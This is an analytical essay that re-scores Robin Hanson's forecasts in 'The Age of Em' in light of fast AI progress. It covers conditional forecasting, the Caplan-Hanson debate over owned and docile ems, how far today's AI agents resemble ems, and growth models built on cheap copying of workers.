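Bookmakers handle conditions by calling the bet off and returning the stakes if the condition fails. Imagine a ticket that costs *p* pounds. It pays £1 if the bridge opens and the ferry empties, and nothing if the bridge opens and the ferry stays full. If the bridge never opens, the buyer gets *p* back. The price is fair when it equals the average return:

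p = P(A and C) × 1 + (1 − P(A)) × p

Solving for *p* gives P(A and C) / P(A), which is P(C|A). With the economist's figures, the fair price is 90p both before the council runs short of money (0.54 / 0.60) and afterwards (0.09 / 0.10).

The refund also means that if the council drops the bridge, nobody learns whether 90p was a good price. The forecast goes unscored, and should count as neither a success nor a failure. Logic textbooks treat "if A, then C" as true whenever A is false. By that rule, a forecaster whose premise has a 3 per cent chance of coming true, and whose consequence would follow only one time in ten, has a 97 per cent chance of being right, almost entirely because the premise is likely to be false.

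Hanson's method leaves most forecasts unscored. He wanted a hundred books on a hundred scenarios, some with no more than a one per cent chance. If one scenario comes true, readers can score only the book about it. The other ninety-nine authors may have reasoned well, but they had little risk of being shown wrong if they didn't.

P(A) matters to anyone deciding what to read. In Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*, Hanson said that emulation might plausibly arrive within the next century, "which is why I think it's an interesting scenario". If P(A) falls, his book is less worth reading, even if its reasoning is still as good.

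### Slow AI on both sides of the argument

Hanson predicted that emulation would come first because he expected other AI to improve slowly, without the large jumps he called "lumpy" when he spoke to AI Impacts. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) names the slow arrival of other AI as one of the book's most important assumptions. Both the date and the social consequences that the book predicts depend on it. For example, if software can do a lawyer's work for less than it costs to run an em lawyer, nobody will pay to copy her.

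In his Overcoming Bias post on why the em era will happen, Hanson explained why he expected ems to keep their jobs. Computers are gaining on people partly because chips keep improving and brains don't. Ems would run on the same chips as other software, so other software would lose that advantage. Hanson expected brain software to remain better for a long time at the tasks brains do best, because its parts work together so closely. Programmers build software from separate modules, which makes it smaller and quicker to write but also quicker to decay. He even expected ems to win back jobs that humans had lost to computers, because ems would soon be much cheaper than humans.

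But a language model is a single trained network that does many kinds of work, not a collection of hand-written modules. So the development that made his timing wrong also weakens his reasons for thinking that ems would find work.

He wrote that the scenario would still be "pretty relevant" even if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income soon after they appeared. That is plausible for his account of how ems would treat one another, but not for the claim that they would do most of the world's work.

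The order of arrival can matter a lot. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one of Hanson's forecasts has a 50 per cent chance of coming true if ems arrive before other human-level AI, and a 10 per cent chance if they arrive after it. Someone who thinks that ems come first in 80 per cent of the futures that contain them will give the forecast a chance of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42 per cent. If that share drops to 10 per cent, the forecast's chance drops to 14 per cent, because ems now arrive second in most of those futures. A defender can restore the 50 per cent by adding "ems arrive first" to the premise, but hardly anyone expects that premise to come true.

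In a May 2017 message on the site Daily Speculations, Hanson wrote that his forecasts "don't really depend much on when" the transition happens. He added that they depend mainly on society not changing too much before then. If emulation takes fifty years longer than he expected and the world stays much as it is, the same analysis applies. The analysis is much less likely to apply if capable AI agents arrive several decades before emulation, because they would probably change wages, firms and the law in the meantime.

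### One mistake as evidence about the forecaster

Some of the consequences Hanson derives don't depend on the pace of AI, but his mistake about that pace is still evidence about how likely those derivations are to be sound, which anyone who uses them has to judge. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. The essay argues for far less confidence than that, because the chance that the model is flawed is much larger than one in a billion.

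Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let R stand for "Hanson's derivations are reliable" and E for "he gets the timing of AI wrong":

P(R|E) = P(R) × P(E|R) / [P(R) × P(E|R) + P(not R) × P(E|not R)]

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the derivations are as likely to be reliable as not. Suppose also that AI's timing is so hard to predict that a forecaster with reliable derivations would still get the date wrong 60 per cent of the time, and one with unreliable derivations 80 per cent of the time. A wrong date then lowers the chance that the derivations are reliable from 0.5 to 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. If the reliable forecaster would get the date wrong only 20 per cent of the time, and the unreliable one still 80 per cent, a wrong date lowers that chance to 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.2.

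Suppose a consequence C has a 50 per cent chance of following from the premise A if the derivations are reliable and a 10 per cent chance if they aren't. P(C|A) starts at 30 per cent and falls to about 27 per cent in the mild case and to 18 per cent in the harsh one.

Many AI researchers also misjudged the pace of AI, which suggests the mistake was easy to make. Hanson also used quite different methods for his two forecasts, multiplying a few informal estimates to date AI but deriving em wages from supply and demand. But most of those researchers expected human-level AI much sooner than he did, and he knew it. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander accused Hanson of an isolated demand for rigour, because Hanson rejected their forecasts but doesn't seem to have asked a single neuroscientist when emulation might be possible.

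Alexander also looked up some of the references, which is more useful than drawing inferences from a date. Hanson claims that extra research funding usually brings much less than a proportionate gain in progress. The paper he cites is about public spending on agricultural research and crop yields, which is weak support for a claim about AI. But Alexander also describes strange general statements in the book that the references fully confirmed. If a reader can check a derivation directly, the date adds little. The mild case seems nearer the truth for the parts that rest on ordinary economics, but it may be too generous for the parts where Hanson had to choose between conflicting kinds of evidence.

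A reader should also avoid counting the same mistake twice. If a derivation's only error is that it assumes slow AI, correcting that assumption is enough.

### Hanson's own odds

Hanson expected his analysis to "usefully inform" at least 30 per cent of the futures in which his key assumptions held. In an interview with Hanson, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Andy Fitch says that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. The two figures are far apart but don't conflict, since a forecast can be useful without being right about everything.

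The figure without the condition is less certain. Hanson quotes it as 5 per cent in his Overcoming Bias post, while Alexander quoted it as 10 per cent in May 2016, a few days before the hardback came out. Hanson published a revised paperback in June 2018 with 18 per cent more text, so he may have lowered the figure between editions. But Alexander's quotations contain several typing errors, which suggests he copied them by hand, so the 10 could be another error. This evidence doesn't show which edition contains which number. The 5 per cent figure is safer to attribute to Hanson because he was quoting himself.

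We can roughly estimate his confidence in his premise from either number. If the analysis is useful in 30 per cent of the futures where the assumptions hold, and in 5 per cent of all futures, then the assumptions have at most a one in six chance of holding. If the second figure is 10 per cent, they have at most a one in three chance. He wrote "at least" both times, so these estimates are loose. Still, they suggest that when he wrote the book, he thought his key assumptions would probably fail. Critics who treat the success of language models as a refutation attribute more confidence to the book than it expresses.

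Hanson's blog post, which raised the unconditional figure to 80 per cent, is a better target for criticism. He wrote it after the book appeared and probably before late 2021, since his example of up-to-date software is Windows 10. If the book can be a useful guide only to a world with ems, the new figure implies at least an 80 per cent chance that ems arrive. He based the increase on further thought about how software competes, not on any new result in brain scanning. He concluded that ems would find work whenever they came, provided that no single team invented human-level AI. The 80 per cent therefore depends heavily on the assumption that has held up worst since, the one about the pace of AI, and it should be lowered much more than the original 30.

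He offered to bet at even odds, as if the new figure of 80 per cent were only 50. If 80 per cent was right, he would gain an average of 60p for every pound staked. He would win if em work earned more than X per cent of world income for some period within the first D economic doublings after ems became as cheap as the median human worker, and if the book was a useful guide to that period.

Besides lacking values for D and X, the bet has no winner if ems never become that cheap, because the count of doublings never begins. Hanson called his 80 per cent unconditional, but the bet he proposed is conditional, so he can't lose it by being wrong about whether ems will arrive. He can lose his bet with Barnett that way, but that bet doesn't test what em society would be like.

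The word "useful" is also vague. One reader commented under the same post that the exact mechanism isn't likely to happen, but that the book's economics often comes to mind when imagining a world with abundant language models. By that standard the book is already a useful guide, even though there are no ems. To make the claim testable, someone would have to list specific statements from the book before ems arrive and recruit judges with no stake in the result. They would also need a comparison. For example, they could ask two similar groups of economists, only one of which had read the book, to forecast em society, and see later whether the readers did better. Without something like this, nobody can score "at least 30 per cent" as a forecast, although it is a sincere report of how confident Hanson felt.

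### Long chains and fine detail

A critic could accept everything so far and still think the failure is damaging, because the book is built as a chain of inferences. Such a chain, like a year-by-year forecast, becomes less likely to be right with every step. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a conclusion ten steps from the premise has a 35 per cent chance, and one twenty steps away has 12 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the 2008 debate, later wrote an extinction scenario with Nate Soares. *Resources for Part II*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that each choice in such a scenario may seem plausible in isolation, but that the choices soon add up.

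Detail also tends to make a story more convincing while making the whole story less likely. Hanson spends two pages on the swear words of the future. He went into so much detail to keep himself from thinking about the future too abstractly, and he hoped the result would read more like a history text or a business casebook than a comic book. But he told Fitch that when nobody understands why a practice exists, he assumes it will continue, so he expects ems to swear because people do now. That assumption is sensible when forecasting next year, but it is rather weak when forecasting the largest change in ten thousand years.

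Hanson also told Fitch that he makes simplifying assumptions wherever he needs them to get concrete results, and compared this to looking for keys under the lamppost. One assumption is that engineers can't do much to an em beyond copying it and changing its speed. Alexander thinks employers would quickly find ways to keep ems permanently on the equivalent of stimulants, or to control their sense of reward directly. The book's chapters on friendship and romance would mostly not apply to such workers. Hanson needs the assumption to say anything about those subjects, but that need isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

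If ems never arrive, nobody will discover where the reasoning went wrong. The forecast of slow AI progress was one of the book's few claims that could be tested within ten years, and it did badly. A critic can fairly ask why anyone should trust the claims that can't be tested yet.

The defence of *The Age of Em* is that its conclusions mostly don't depend on one another. In the introduction, Hanson invites readers to skip around because sections rarely depend much on earlier ones. Suppose ten conclusions each follow separately from the premise, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is still 35 per cent, but on average nine will be, and a reader who wants a rough guide can accept one mistake in ten.

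This works only if the conclusions are separate. Suppose all ten also depend on one further assumption, which has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and all fail if it is false. On average four or five will be right, but the actual result will be either about nine or none. Caplan's objection about who gets copied concerns a shared assumption of this kind, and so does Alexander's about altering ems. The sections on em psychology and social life share several such assumptions, so they could fail together, while the sections on hardware and wages share fewer.

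Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that Hanson greatly overstates the difference between a world of ems and a world of general AI. His short assessment on Bet On It, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, calls the difference modest because employers would choose the most robot-like humans to emulate. If so, it hardly matters to the economics that language models came first, and the material on ems' love lives was a mistake from the beginning. Caplan also thinks political, technological and social bottlenecks will stop the world economy from ever doubling in a year, whatever happens with AI. These objections don't depend on which technology arrives first, and if they are right, they are more serious problems for the book than its timing error.

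The critics have the stronger argument about fine detail, as they already did in 2016. Their case is weaker against conclusions that follow from the premise in only a step or two.

### Rescoring the forecasts

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) addresses a similar problem with older claims about AI. It proposes a scheme for breaking predictions down and classifying them, and tries out its tools for judging them on five famous examples, from the original Dartmouth conference to the work of Ray Kurzweil. Hanson's forecasts also need breaking down before anyone decides how many to keep.

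The first step is to restate the premise as broadly as each argument allows. Hanson's introduction makes this easy because he builds his premise from two guesses. One, which he calls very common, is that the next great era will begin with robots smart enough to replace human workers wholesale. The other is that the first such robots will be ems. For each conclusion, one can remove the words about a scanned brain and check whether the argument still works. The fall in the contract lawyer's pay requires only a worker that can do her job and that firms can copy cheaply, while her need for a rest requires a scanned brain.

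A few conclusions don't depend on anyone ever building an em or an AI. For example, Hanson argues that growth must eventually run into physical limits, and that unless governments everywhere control reproduction, the population will then rise until most of our descendants live near subsistence.

The next step is to list the assumptions behind both the date and the consequences. The main one is that other software improves slowly and piecemeal. Another is Hanson's condition that society stays much the same until ems arrive, which he could count on only if AI improved slowly. The probabilities should then change only for the conclusions that use these assumptions.

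| Forecast | Needs a scanned brain | Needs slow AI | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay falls towards the cost of hardware | No | No | Unchanged |
| Ems do most of the world's paid work | Yes | Yes | Much lower |
| Ems tire after an hour or two of work | Yes | No | Unchanged for ems, no use for other AI |
| Poor ems hold more conservative values | Yes | Partly, since AI may change society first | Somewhat lower |

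A forecast marked "unchanged" may still be unlikely. The one about conservative values, for example, was already weak before language models. A reader who has become less confident in Hanson's judgement can also slightly lower their confidence in every forecast in the table.

A forecaster can explain away any failure by broadening the premise afterwards. To help prevent this, the forecaster may remove only those properties that the original argument never used, and must write down the broader forecast before looking at the results. This produces a new forecast with a new premise. For example, "If firms can cheaply copy a worker that does a lawyer's job, lawyers' pay will fall towards the cost of running the copies" could turn out to be false even if nobody ever scans a brain.

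## Checking which premises AI agents meet

A scanned brain is only one part of Hanson's premise, and AI agents may meet some of the other parts but not all. Suppose the river town's council gives up on the bridge, and a company opens a cheap cable car instead. The economist had forecast that the bridge would take the ferry's foot passengers and lead to a lorry park on the far bank. She can keep the ferry forecast because it requires only a quick, cheap way for people to cross, which the cable car provides. She has to drop the lorry park forecast because it requires a road.

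Hanson's arguments rely on at least six properties of ems. The table pairs each property with a conclusion from *The Age of Em* that depends on it.

| Property | A conclusion that needs it | Do AI agents have it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap exact copies | One em trains for a job, and many copies do it | Yes, as far as chips allow |
| Adjustable speed | Bosses run faster than their staff | Partly |
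| Human-like motives | A lovesick em goes back to a version saved before the trouble began | Nobody knows |
| Workers who own themselves and earn wages | Clans invest in the firms where their members work | No |
| Many competing suppliers | Pay falls towards the cost of hardware | Partly |
| Skills that stay useful for a long career | Ems work for a century with little retraining | No |

### Copies, speed and motives

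Copying a trained model costs about as little as Hanson imagined, but every copy needs chips to run on, so the supply of chips limits how many copies can run, as it would for ems. Demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

AI agents are less like Hanson's ems in speed. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so a firm could get a job done in half the time for the same total cost. Buyers of AI mostly choose how long a model works before it answers. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at four levels of reasoning effort. More effort usually means a later and more expensive answer, which the buyer hopes will be better. An agent can run as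 slowly as its owner likes, because it can wait between steps at almost no cost. Speeding it up is harder, because a language model has to write each word before it can write the next.

Ems want what the scanned people wanted, but AI agents get their aims from training, in which developers reward the behaviour they are looking for. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares this reward to an employment contract. Neither covers every situation, so even when an agent is clearly pursuing something, its designer can't be sure what it is. The same paper cites experiments in which language models chose much as textbook economic agents do, weighing outcomes by their probability. That should help economists predict how agents respond to prices. But agents that choose consistently can still want quite different things, so the experiments don't support forecasts about love or loyalty.

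### Owners and competitors

Hanson's ems can own property, and they remember agreeing to the work they do. But AI models belong to the companies that train them. Customers can use most of the strongest models only through the owner's servers, and their payments go to the owner. The model earns nothing and cannot resign.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough chips can run copies. Hanson similarly expected a few ems to let everyone copy them for free, though he expected most to work hard to prevent the theft of their minds. With an open-weight model, the developer makes that choice rather than the model itself.

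Open-weight models also help measure competition, because their lag behind closed models shows how soon outsiders can match the leading companies. Edwards and Emberson found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025 the gap was about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer gaps of six to seven months in cyber security and about seven months in a visual test of furniture assembly.

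Four months may be too low even as an average. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private tests may overstate it, though, because testers often access open models through outside providers, and a provider that runs a model badly lowers its score.

The closed suppliers also compete with one another. In Edwards and Emberson's table, the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all score between 155 and 160, with overlapping margins of error. Four leading companies are far fewer than the thousand or so people whose copies would fill Hanson's cities, but with open models a few months behind, they are probably enough to stop any one company from charging much above cost for work that older models can do.

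### Seven weeks and a century

AI models don't stay in the lead for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the top model on the Epoch index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year. The longest lead since then was by OpenAI's o1, which lasted a little over three months according to Epoch AI. Companies also replace their own models quickly. Anthropic released five versions of its flagship model, Opus, between May 2025 and April 2026, about one every twelve weeks.

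The typical em works for a subjective century without much retraining. At a thousand times human speed, that century takes about five calendar weeks, less than the seven weeks a leading model keeps its place. But the em economy doubles every month, so it more than doubles during one em's career, while today's world economy, at its 2000 to 2019 growth rate, grows by about half a per cent in seven weeks. Relative to how fast the world around each changes, the model loses its place far sooner than the em finishes its career.

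This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a model that is no longer the best can still do useful work. A firm may keep an old model because it is cheap or because the staff are used to working with it. A closed model is available only as long as its owner offers it, but anyone who has saved an open-weight model can run it indefinitely.

The larger difference between ems and AI agents is how firms can retain their experience. A reader on Econlib asked why anyone would leave an em running once it had finished a task, and Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. An AI agent can save what it learns as notes for a newer model to read. The firm can keep that knowledge without running the old agent, so Hanson's conclusions about older workers and retirement mostly don't apply.

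### Caplan's owned and docile workers

Caplan predicts that most ems would be slaves, because people feel little sympathy for anything they don't regard as human, and so the law wouldn't protect ems. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he predicts that people would treat ems worse than they treat animals, and more like characters in a video game. Humans would also decide whose brain to copy and what conditions each copy woke up to, so owners could choose whatever was most profitable.

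Caplan believes that slavery would be most profitable because copying lets owners learn what their slaves can do. An owner who doesn't know this has to guess at a quota, and if he guesses too high, he punishes people who could never have met it. In Caplan's (2016) example, an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile would have to kill nine slaves in ten. Owners in the past therefore often added rewards to their threats. An owner of ems could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieve, and demand the same from every later copy. Docile ems would be even cheaper, since owners wouldn't have to spend anything on frightening them.

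Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, replied that the rights to control a worker's pain, actions and income are separate, and that owners often did better without using all three. Full control suited rowing galleys and picking cotton. In complex jobs, where slaves needed judgement and could sabotage the work, owners tended to allow more freedom and let slaves keep some of their earnings. Most em jobs would be complex, so Hanson expects that debt would motivate ems well enough. He found no data on the price of docile slaves, but in personality research docility is associated with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. He conceded that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive em could fill an entire slave sector.

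He also argued that ems would start out free. The first scans would destroy the brain, so he expects the people scanned to be highly paid volunteers with reason to think their copies will be treated well. Otherwise, as he wrote in *Caplan Debate Status*, someone would have to kill people against their will to scan them.

The historical evidence on both sides is thin. The blogger Hansen, in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), called Hanson's review of the literature too quick and some of its statements simply wrong. Caplan relied mainly on the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson's best argument seems to be the one about volunteers, which doesn't depend on the history of slavery but covers only the first generation of ems.

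### Five random pages

In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson listed conclusions from his book that he thought would hold however docile ems were, including low wages, fast growth, the effect of traffic on the size of cities, the use of spurs, and training a few copies and employing many. To test Caplan's claim that the book was at least 90 per cent wrong, Hanson challenged him to check five random pages.

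Caplan used a random number generator to pick pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he quoted 23 passages and commented on each. Hanson set four aside in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He thought Caplan had misread two, Caplan had said he couldn't judge one, and the fourth was a dispute over the word "participate".

Sorting the passages by the property they depend on takes some judgement. For example, the table lists passages about cities under speed, because Hanson expects ems to crowd together to avoid delays that only a fast mind would notice.

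| Property needed | Subjects | Accepted | "Very vague, but ok" | Rejected | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap copies and competition | Growth, copied teams, human wages, redistribution among retired humans | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Workers who own themselves | Product variety, human retirement, humans' share of wealth | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| High speed | Cities, humans as outsiders | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
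| Human-like motives | Identity, clans, brands, excuses | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| None of the six | Small innovations, computer security | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 |

Caplan clearly accepted four claims, all about competition, copying or the position of humans. He agreed that an em economy would grow faster than ours, though he meant a few percentage points a year. He also agreed that productive firms could copy whole teams and displace weaker firms, and that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems. Finally, he accepted that humans could live as retirees, but for a different reason than Hanson. Hanson hopes that ems will respect human property, while Caplan thinks that property would be safe because ems would own nothing.

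Half of the twelve claims Caplan rejected concern identity, clans and similar subjects, and his usual objection is that robot-like ems wouldn't behave that way. Two more depend on whether ems can own wealth. The remaining four have little to do with docility. For example, Caplan asked why computer viruses wouldn't harm ems as germs harm us, and why virtual workers would need larger cities when telecommuting has had so little effect on our cities. Hanson answered that some operating systems are provably secure, and that virtual reality would make remote meetings nearly as good as real ones, but only at short distances. The question about viruses applies unchanged to AI agents.

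Caplan put the total at about 80 per cent wrong and admitted that he didn't quite know how to score the exercise. If only the four clear acceptances count, 19 of the 23 fail, or 83 per cent. Hanson also counted the three that Caplan had called vague, which gave him 7 right out of 19, or 63 per cent wrong. He added that without the six disputes over robot-like ems it would be only 31 per cent, but he gets that figure by treating all six as correct. Leaving them out gives six wrong out of 13, or 46 per cent.

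All of these percentages come from the opinions of one critic, Caplan, who had already taken a side. He also chose which 23 passages to quote from five pages that, by Hanson's count, contain about 35 claims. Passages on the same page tend to share a subject, so the sample is closer to five independent observations than to 23. Hanson's 63 per cent falls to 57 without page 304, which is mostly about identity, and rises to 69 without page 336, which is about the fate of humans. The test also left out three of the book's six parts, including the one on physics, where an em's personality hardly matters.

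Four acceptances are too few to establish a pattern, but they are the ones to expect if Hanson is right about what docility affects, because a docile em is as cheap to copy as a proud one. Most of his list still holds for the same reason. Spurs might be more common among owned workers, since nobody would need their consent to end them. However, Hanson claimed only that docility makes little difference within the usual range of human personality. Workers who never disagree with one another and have no lives outside their jobs are well outside that range, and AI agents may be too.

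### Whose workers AI agents resemble

AI agents are legally and economically much closer to Caplan's workers than to Hanson's. Companies own them, collect whatever they earn and withdraw them when something better is ready. Hanson's argument about volunteers doesn't apply, because developers didn't have to persuade successful people to become AI agents. Caplan's argument about sympathy is probably stronger for AI agents than for ems, since AI agents were never people. Developers also test a model before release and expect every copy to have the same ability, much as Caplan imagined.

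Docility is less certain. In Caplan's scenario, owners would get docile ems by copying someone whose character was known from decades of ordinary life. AI developers have to train for docility, and they can't be sure what the training has produced. They can modify a model far more freely than Hanson assumes anyone could modify an em, but that doesn't help much if they can't check the result. Caplan wrote on Bet On It that humans would stay in charge of politics and business as long as AIs were psychologically robot-like. Whether AI agents meet that condition is an open question, so his conclusion that humans would be rich and safe doesn't follow from ownership alone.

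A forecaster who reuses *The Age of Em* for AI agents should therefore assume that somebody owns the workers, but make no assumption about the workers' motives. Ownership changes who decides to make another copy. Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's 2016 post, couldn't see why ems would want there to be as many ems as possible, and pointed out that nobody builds hardware just to run more free software. Hanson answers that the ems most willing to copy themselves come to outnumber the rest. With AI agents, a company decides, and it will run another copy if a customer pays more than the copy costs.

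## Deriving wages, population and growth from cheap copying

An extra copy is worth running if it earns more than it costs, whoever makes the decision. Hanson derives wages, population and much of his growth forecast from this rule. Suppose human contract lawyers charge £40 an hour, and a computer that can run an equally good lawyer at human speed costs £40,000. The buyer gives up 5 per cent a year in interest, or £2,000. If computers halve in price every two years, the machine also loses value, initially at a rate of about £13,900 a year. These two costs come to £1.81 an hour over the 8,760 hours in a year, and a kilowatt-hour of electricity at 19p brings the total to £2. Hanson prices computers the same way in his 2001 growth paper, though he leaves out electricity and wear.

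Someone who runs a copy for £2 an hour and charges £40 makes £38 an hour, so somebody will run another. Whoever runs each new copy has to charge less to attract clients. Suppose clients spend £40 million a week on contract law whatever the fee. They buy a million hours at £40 and twenty million at £2. The number of copies grows until the fee falls to £2, because an extra copy makes a profit above that fee and a loss below it. Human lawyers then can't charge more than £2 an hour for the same work, and hardly any of them could live on that.

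The fee must also cover training. If it costs £10 million to train the first lawyer and a thousand copies work round the clock for a year, training adds £1.14 to the hourly fee. With a hundred thousand copies, it adds about a penny. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expected some families of copies to decide centrally how many copies to make, so that they could charge enough to recover this cost. A family that charged much more would give somebody a reason to train a rival. He also expected cheap workers to use fewer computers and other aids, since saving labour is worthwhile only when labour is expensive.

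In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) listed falling wages among the conclusions that apply to any robots able to replace people in most jobs, not only ems. He thought only draconian worldwide intervention could stop human wages from falling to the cost of the machines.

### When computers are scarce

Supplying twenty million hours of legal work a week would take about 119,000 computers running nonstop. Suppose factories have built only 24,000, enough for about four million hours. If the human lawyers have left the trade, the fee settles near £10 an hour. Em lawyers bid against one another for the few computers until the rent absorbs the extra £8 an hour. The owners of the hardware collect about £32 million a week.

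If there are only 600 computers, they supply about 100,000 hours. The million hours of human work are still needed, and the fee falls only from £40 to about £36. Human lawyers are hardly affected, even though the technology works and a copy costs £2 an hour at normal hardware prices. The hardware owners collect about £34 for each hour their machines work.

Such profits attract investment in chip factories, and the fee falls towards £2 as more computers arrive. A shortage of computers therefore mainly affects how long wages take to fall and who gains in the meantime. A lasting shortage of something the computers need, such as electricity, would keep the fee above that level, and the gain would go to whoever owned the scarce input. With AI agents, it could go to the chip maker, the data centre or the company that owns the model, depending on which has the fewest competitors.

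### A model in which machines first help and then replace

Computers have been getting cheaper for decades without pushing most wages down. Hanson's 2001 model accounts for this by letting machines do two things. Some help people work, as a word processor helps a lawyer. Others do the person's whole job. Total output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, including buildings and education. An exponent gives the effect of a small increase. If α is 0.25, then 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent. Labour is the sum of human workers, *H*, and machines that can replace them, *U*.

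At first, machines that can replace people cost too much, so *U* is zero. During this period, cheaper ordinary computers raise output, and wages rise with output per person. Firms start buying the machines that replace people once an hour of human work costs as much as an hour of computer time. From then on, the wage follows the price of computers, because a firm that had to pay people more would buy machines instead.

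If steady growth continues, its rate is

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Hanson assumes that general technology grows at 1 per cent a year (*a*), the human population grows at 1.5 per cent (*h*), and computers halve in price every two years, which means they get cheaper at a rate of about 34.7 per cent a year (*p*). His exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. Output then grows at 0.0207 / 0.48, or 4.3 per cent a year, and doubles every 16 years.

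Once machines can replace people, they take over labour's exponent, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. The instantaneous growth rate is then 0.1036 / 0.23, or 45 per cent a year, which compounds to 57 per cent over a year and doubles output every 18 months. The increase Hanson reports does follow from his formula.

In the second stage, the top of the fraction is five times as large because labour gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The bottom is roughly half as large because firms can manufacture workers as well as machines. Today, firms can use some of any extra output to build more machines, but not more people to run them. In the second stage they can build both, then use the additional output to build still more of both.

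The number of machine workers grows faster than output, at about 80 per cent a year, and doubles about every ten months. After six years there are about 120 times as many, output is 15 times as large, and output per worker has fallen to an eighth of its initial level. These figures quantify the population explosion described in the 1994 essay. Humans can still grow rich if they keep a constant share of the capital, because their income then grows with total output.

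In a more gradual version of the model, jobs differ in how much better people are at them than computers. Suppose jobs are ranked by this advantage, and it is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th. Hanson calculates that computers could go from doing 25 per cent of jobs to doing 75 per cent in four years if output per person grew by 22 per cent a year. Computer prices would fall to a quarter of their starting level in that time. The remaining human workers would be in jobs where their advantage was three times as large, so their wage would be three times a quarter, or three-quarters, of what it was.

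Hanson called his figures conservative. If the exponents are 20 per cent larger, output doubles in less than six months. The model is too sensitive to its exponents to give a precise forecast. If technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate, moving less than one percentage point from labour's exponent to that of machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Moving a full point makes growth accelerate without limit.

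Less favourable assumptions also make a large difference. Hanson calculated the first three rows of the table, and the others come from putting different numbers into his formula.

| Assumption | Yearly growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only help people | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months |
| The same, but human-only jobs keep an exponent of 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
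| Machines can do every job, and computers get 8% cheaper a year | 14% | 4.9 years |
| Machines can do every job, but computers stop getting cheaper | 4.3% | 16 years |

Most of the acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If that price never changed, growth would rise only from 2.9 per cent before machines replaced people to 4.3 per cent afterwards.

### How the book reaches one month

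An 18-month doubling time is much longer than the one-month doubling time in *The Age of Em*, which Hanson estimates by a different method. He asks how long a factory or machine shop takes to produce machines of the same quality, variety and total value as the ones it contains. According to a passage in *Book Review*, this takes about one to three months today. Two or three decades earlier, engineers had also sketched designs for systems that could copy nearly all of themselves in six to twelve months.

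His other example, which Caplan quotes on Econlib, is a 3D printer that can print about half its own parts in three days. It would copy itself in about a week if it could make the other half as quickly, or in about five weeks if that half took ten times as long.

Factories don't multiply at this rate today, mainly because nobody is available to run the new ones. Hanson explained in his 2012 talk that a person with a thousand machines isn't much more productive than a person with five hundred. If factories could also make the workers, the whole economy could grow about as fast as its machines can reproduce. He expected further innovation to shorten these times, also considered the estimate from past growth eras, and chose one month as a definite figure for the rest of the book.

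Bill Woolsey asked on Econlib what ems would be producing in such quantities. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its workers need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling and buildings. The output that doubles each month is therefore largely hardware, and humans don't get twice as many new kinds of goods each month.

The factory doubling time is probably too short to use for a whole economy. Suppose a machine shop contains £1 million of machines and makes another £1 million of them in two months, using £600,000 of metal, parts and electricity from other firms. The shop adds only £400,000 of value in that time, so it takes five months to add the value of its own machines. The mines, power stations and steelworks that supply it must double as well, and many of them have far more equipment for each pound of value they add per month. Even the slower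 designs for self-copying systems imply doubling times of six to twelve months.

### What could slow it down

The human-only jobs in the table slow growth only moderately because, in Hanson's formula, more machine work can make up for scarce human work. This isn't always possible. If every new power station needs a human inspector's signature and each inspector can sign only ten a year, the number of new stations can't grow faster than the number of inspectors, however many ems there are. Hanson can reply that an em of an inspector could do this, which leaves only jobs where the law requires or customers insist on a biological human. One such job could hold back the whole economy if everything else depended on it. But if customers merely prefer human waiters, the economy can grow without many more of them.

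Another objection is that construction takes time. In the 2001 model, new capital is ready for use as soon as someone pays for it. But concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, which is nearly the doubling time in the book. Suppose working factories produce output equal to their own value every month, and all of it goes into building more factories. Output would double every three weeks if new factories could start work at once, every two months if each took three months to build, and about every four and a half months if each took a year. Delays of this size rule out a monthly doubling but still allow growth far faster than any in history.

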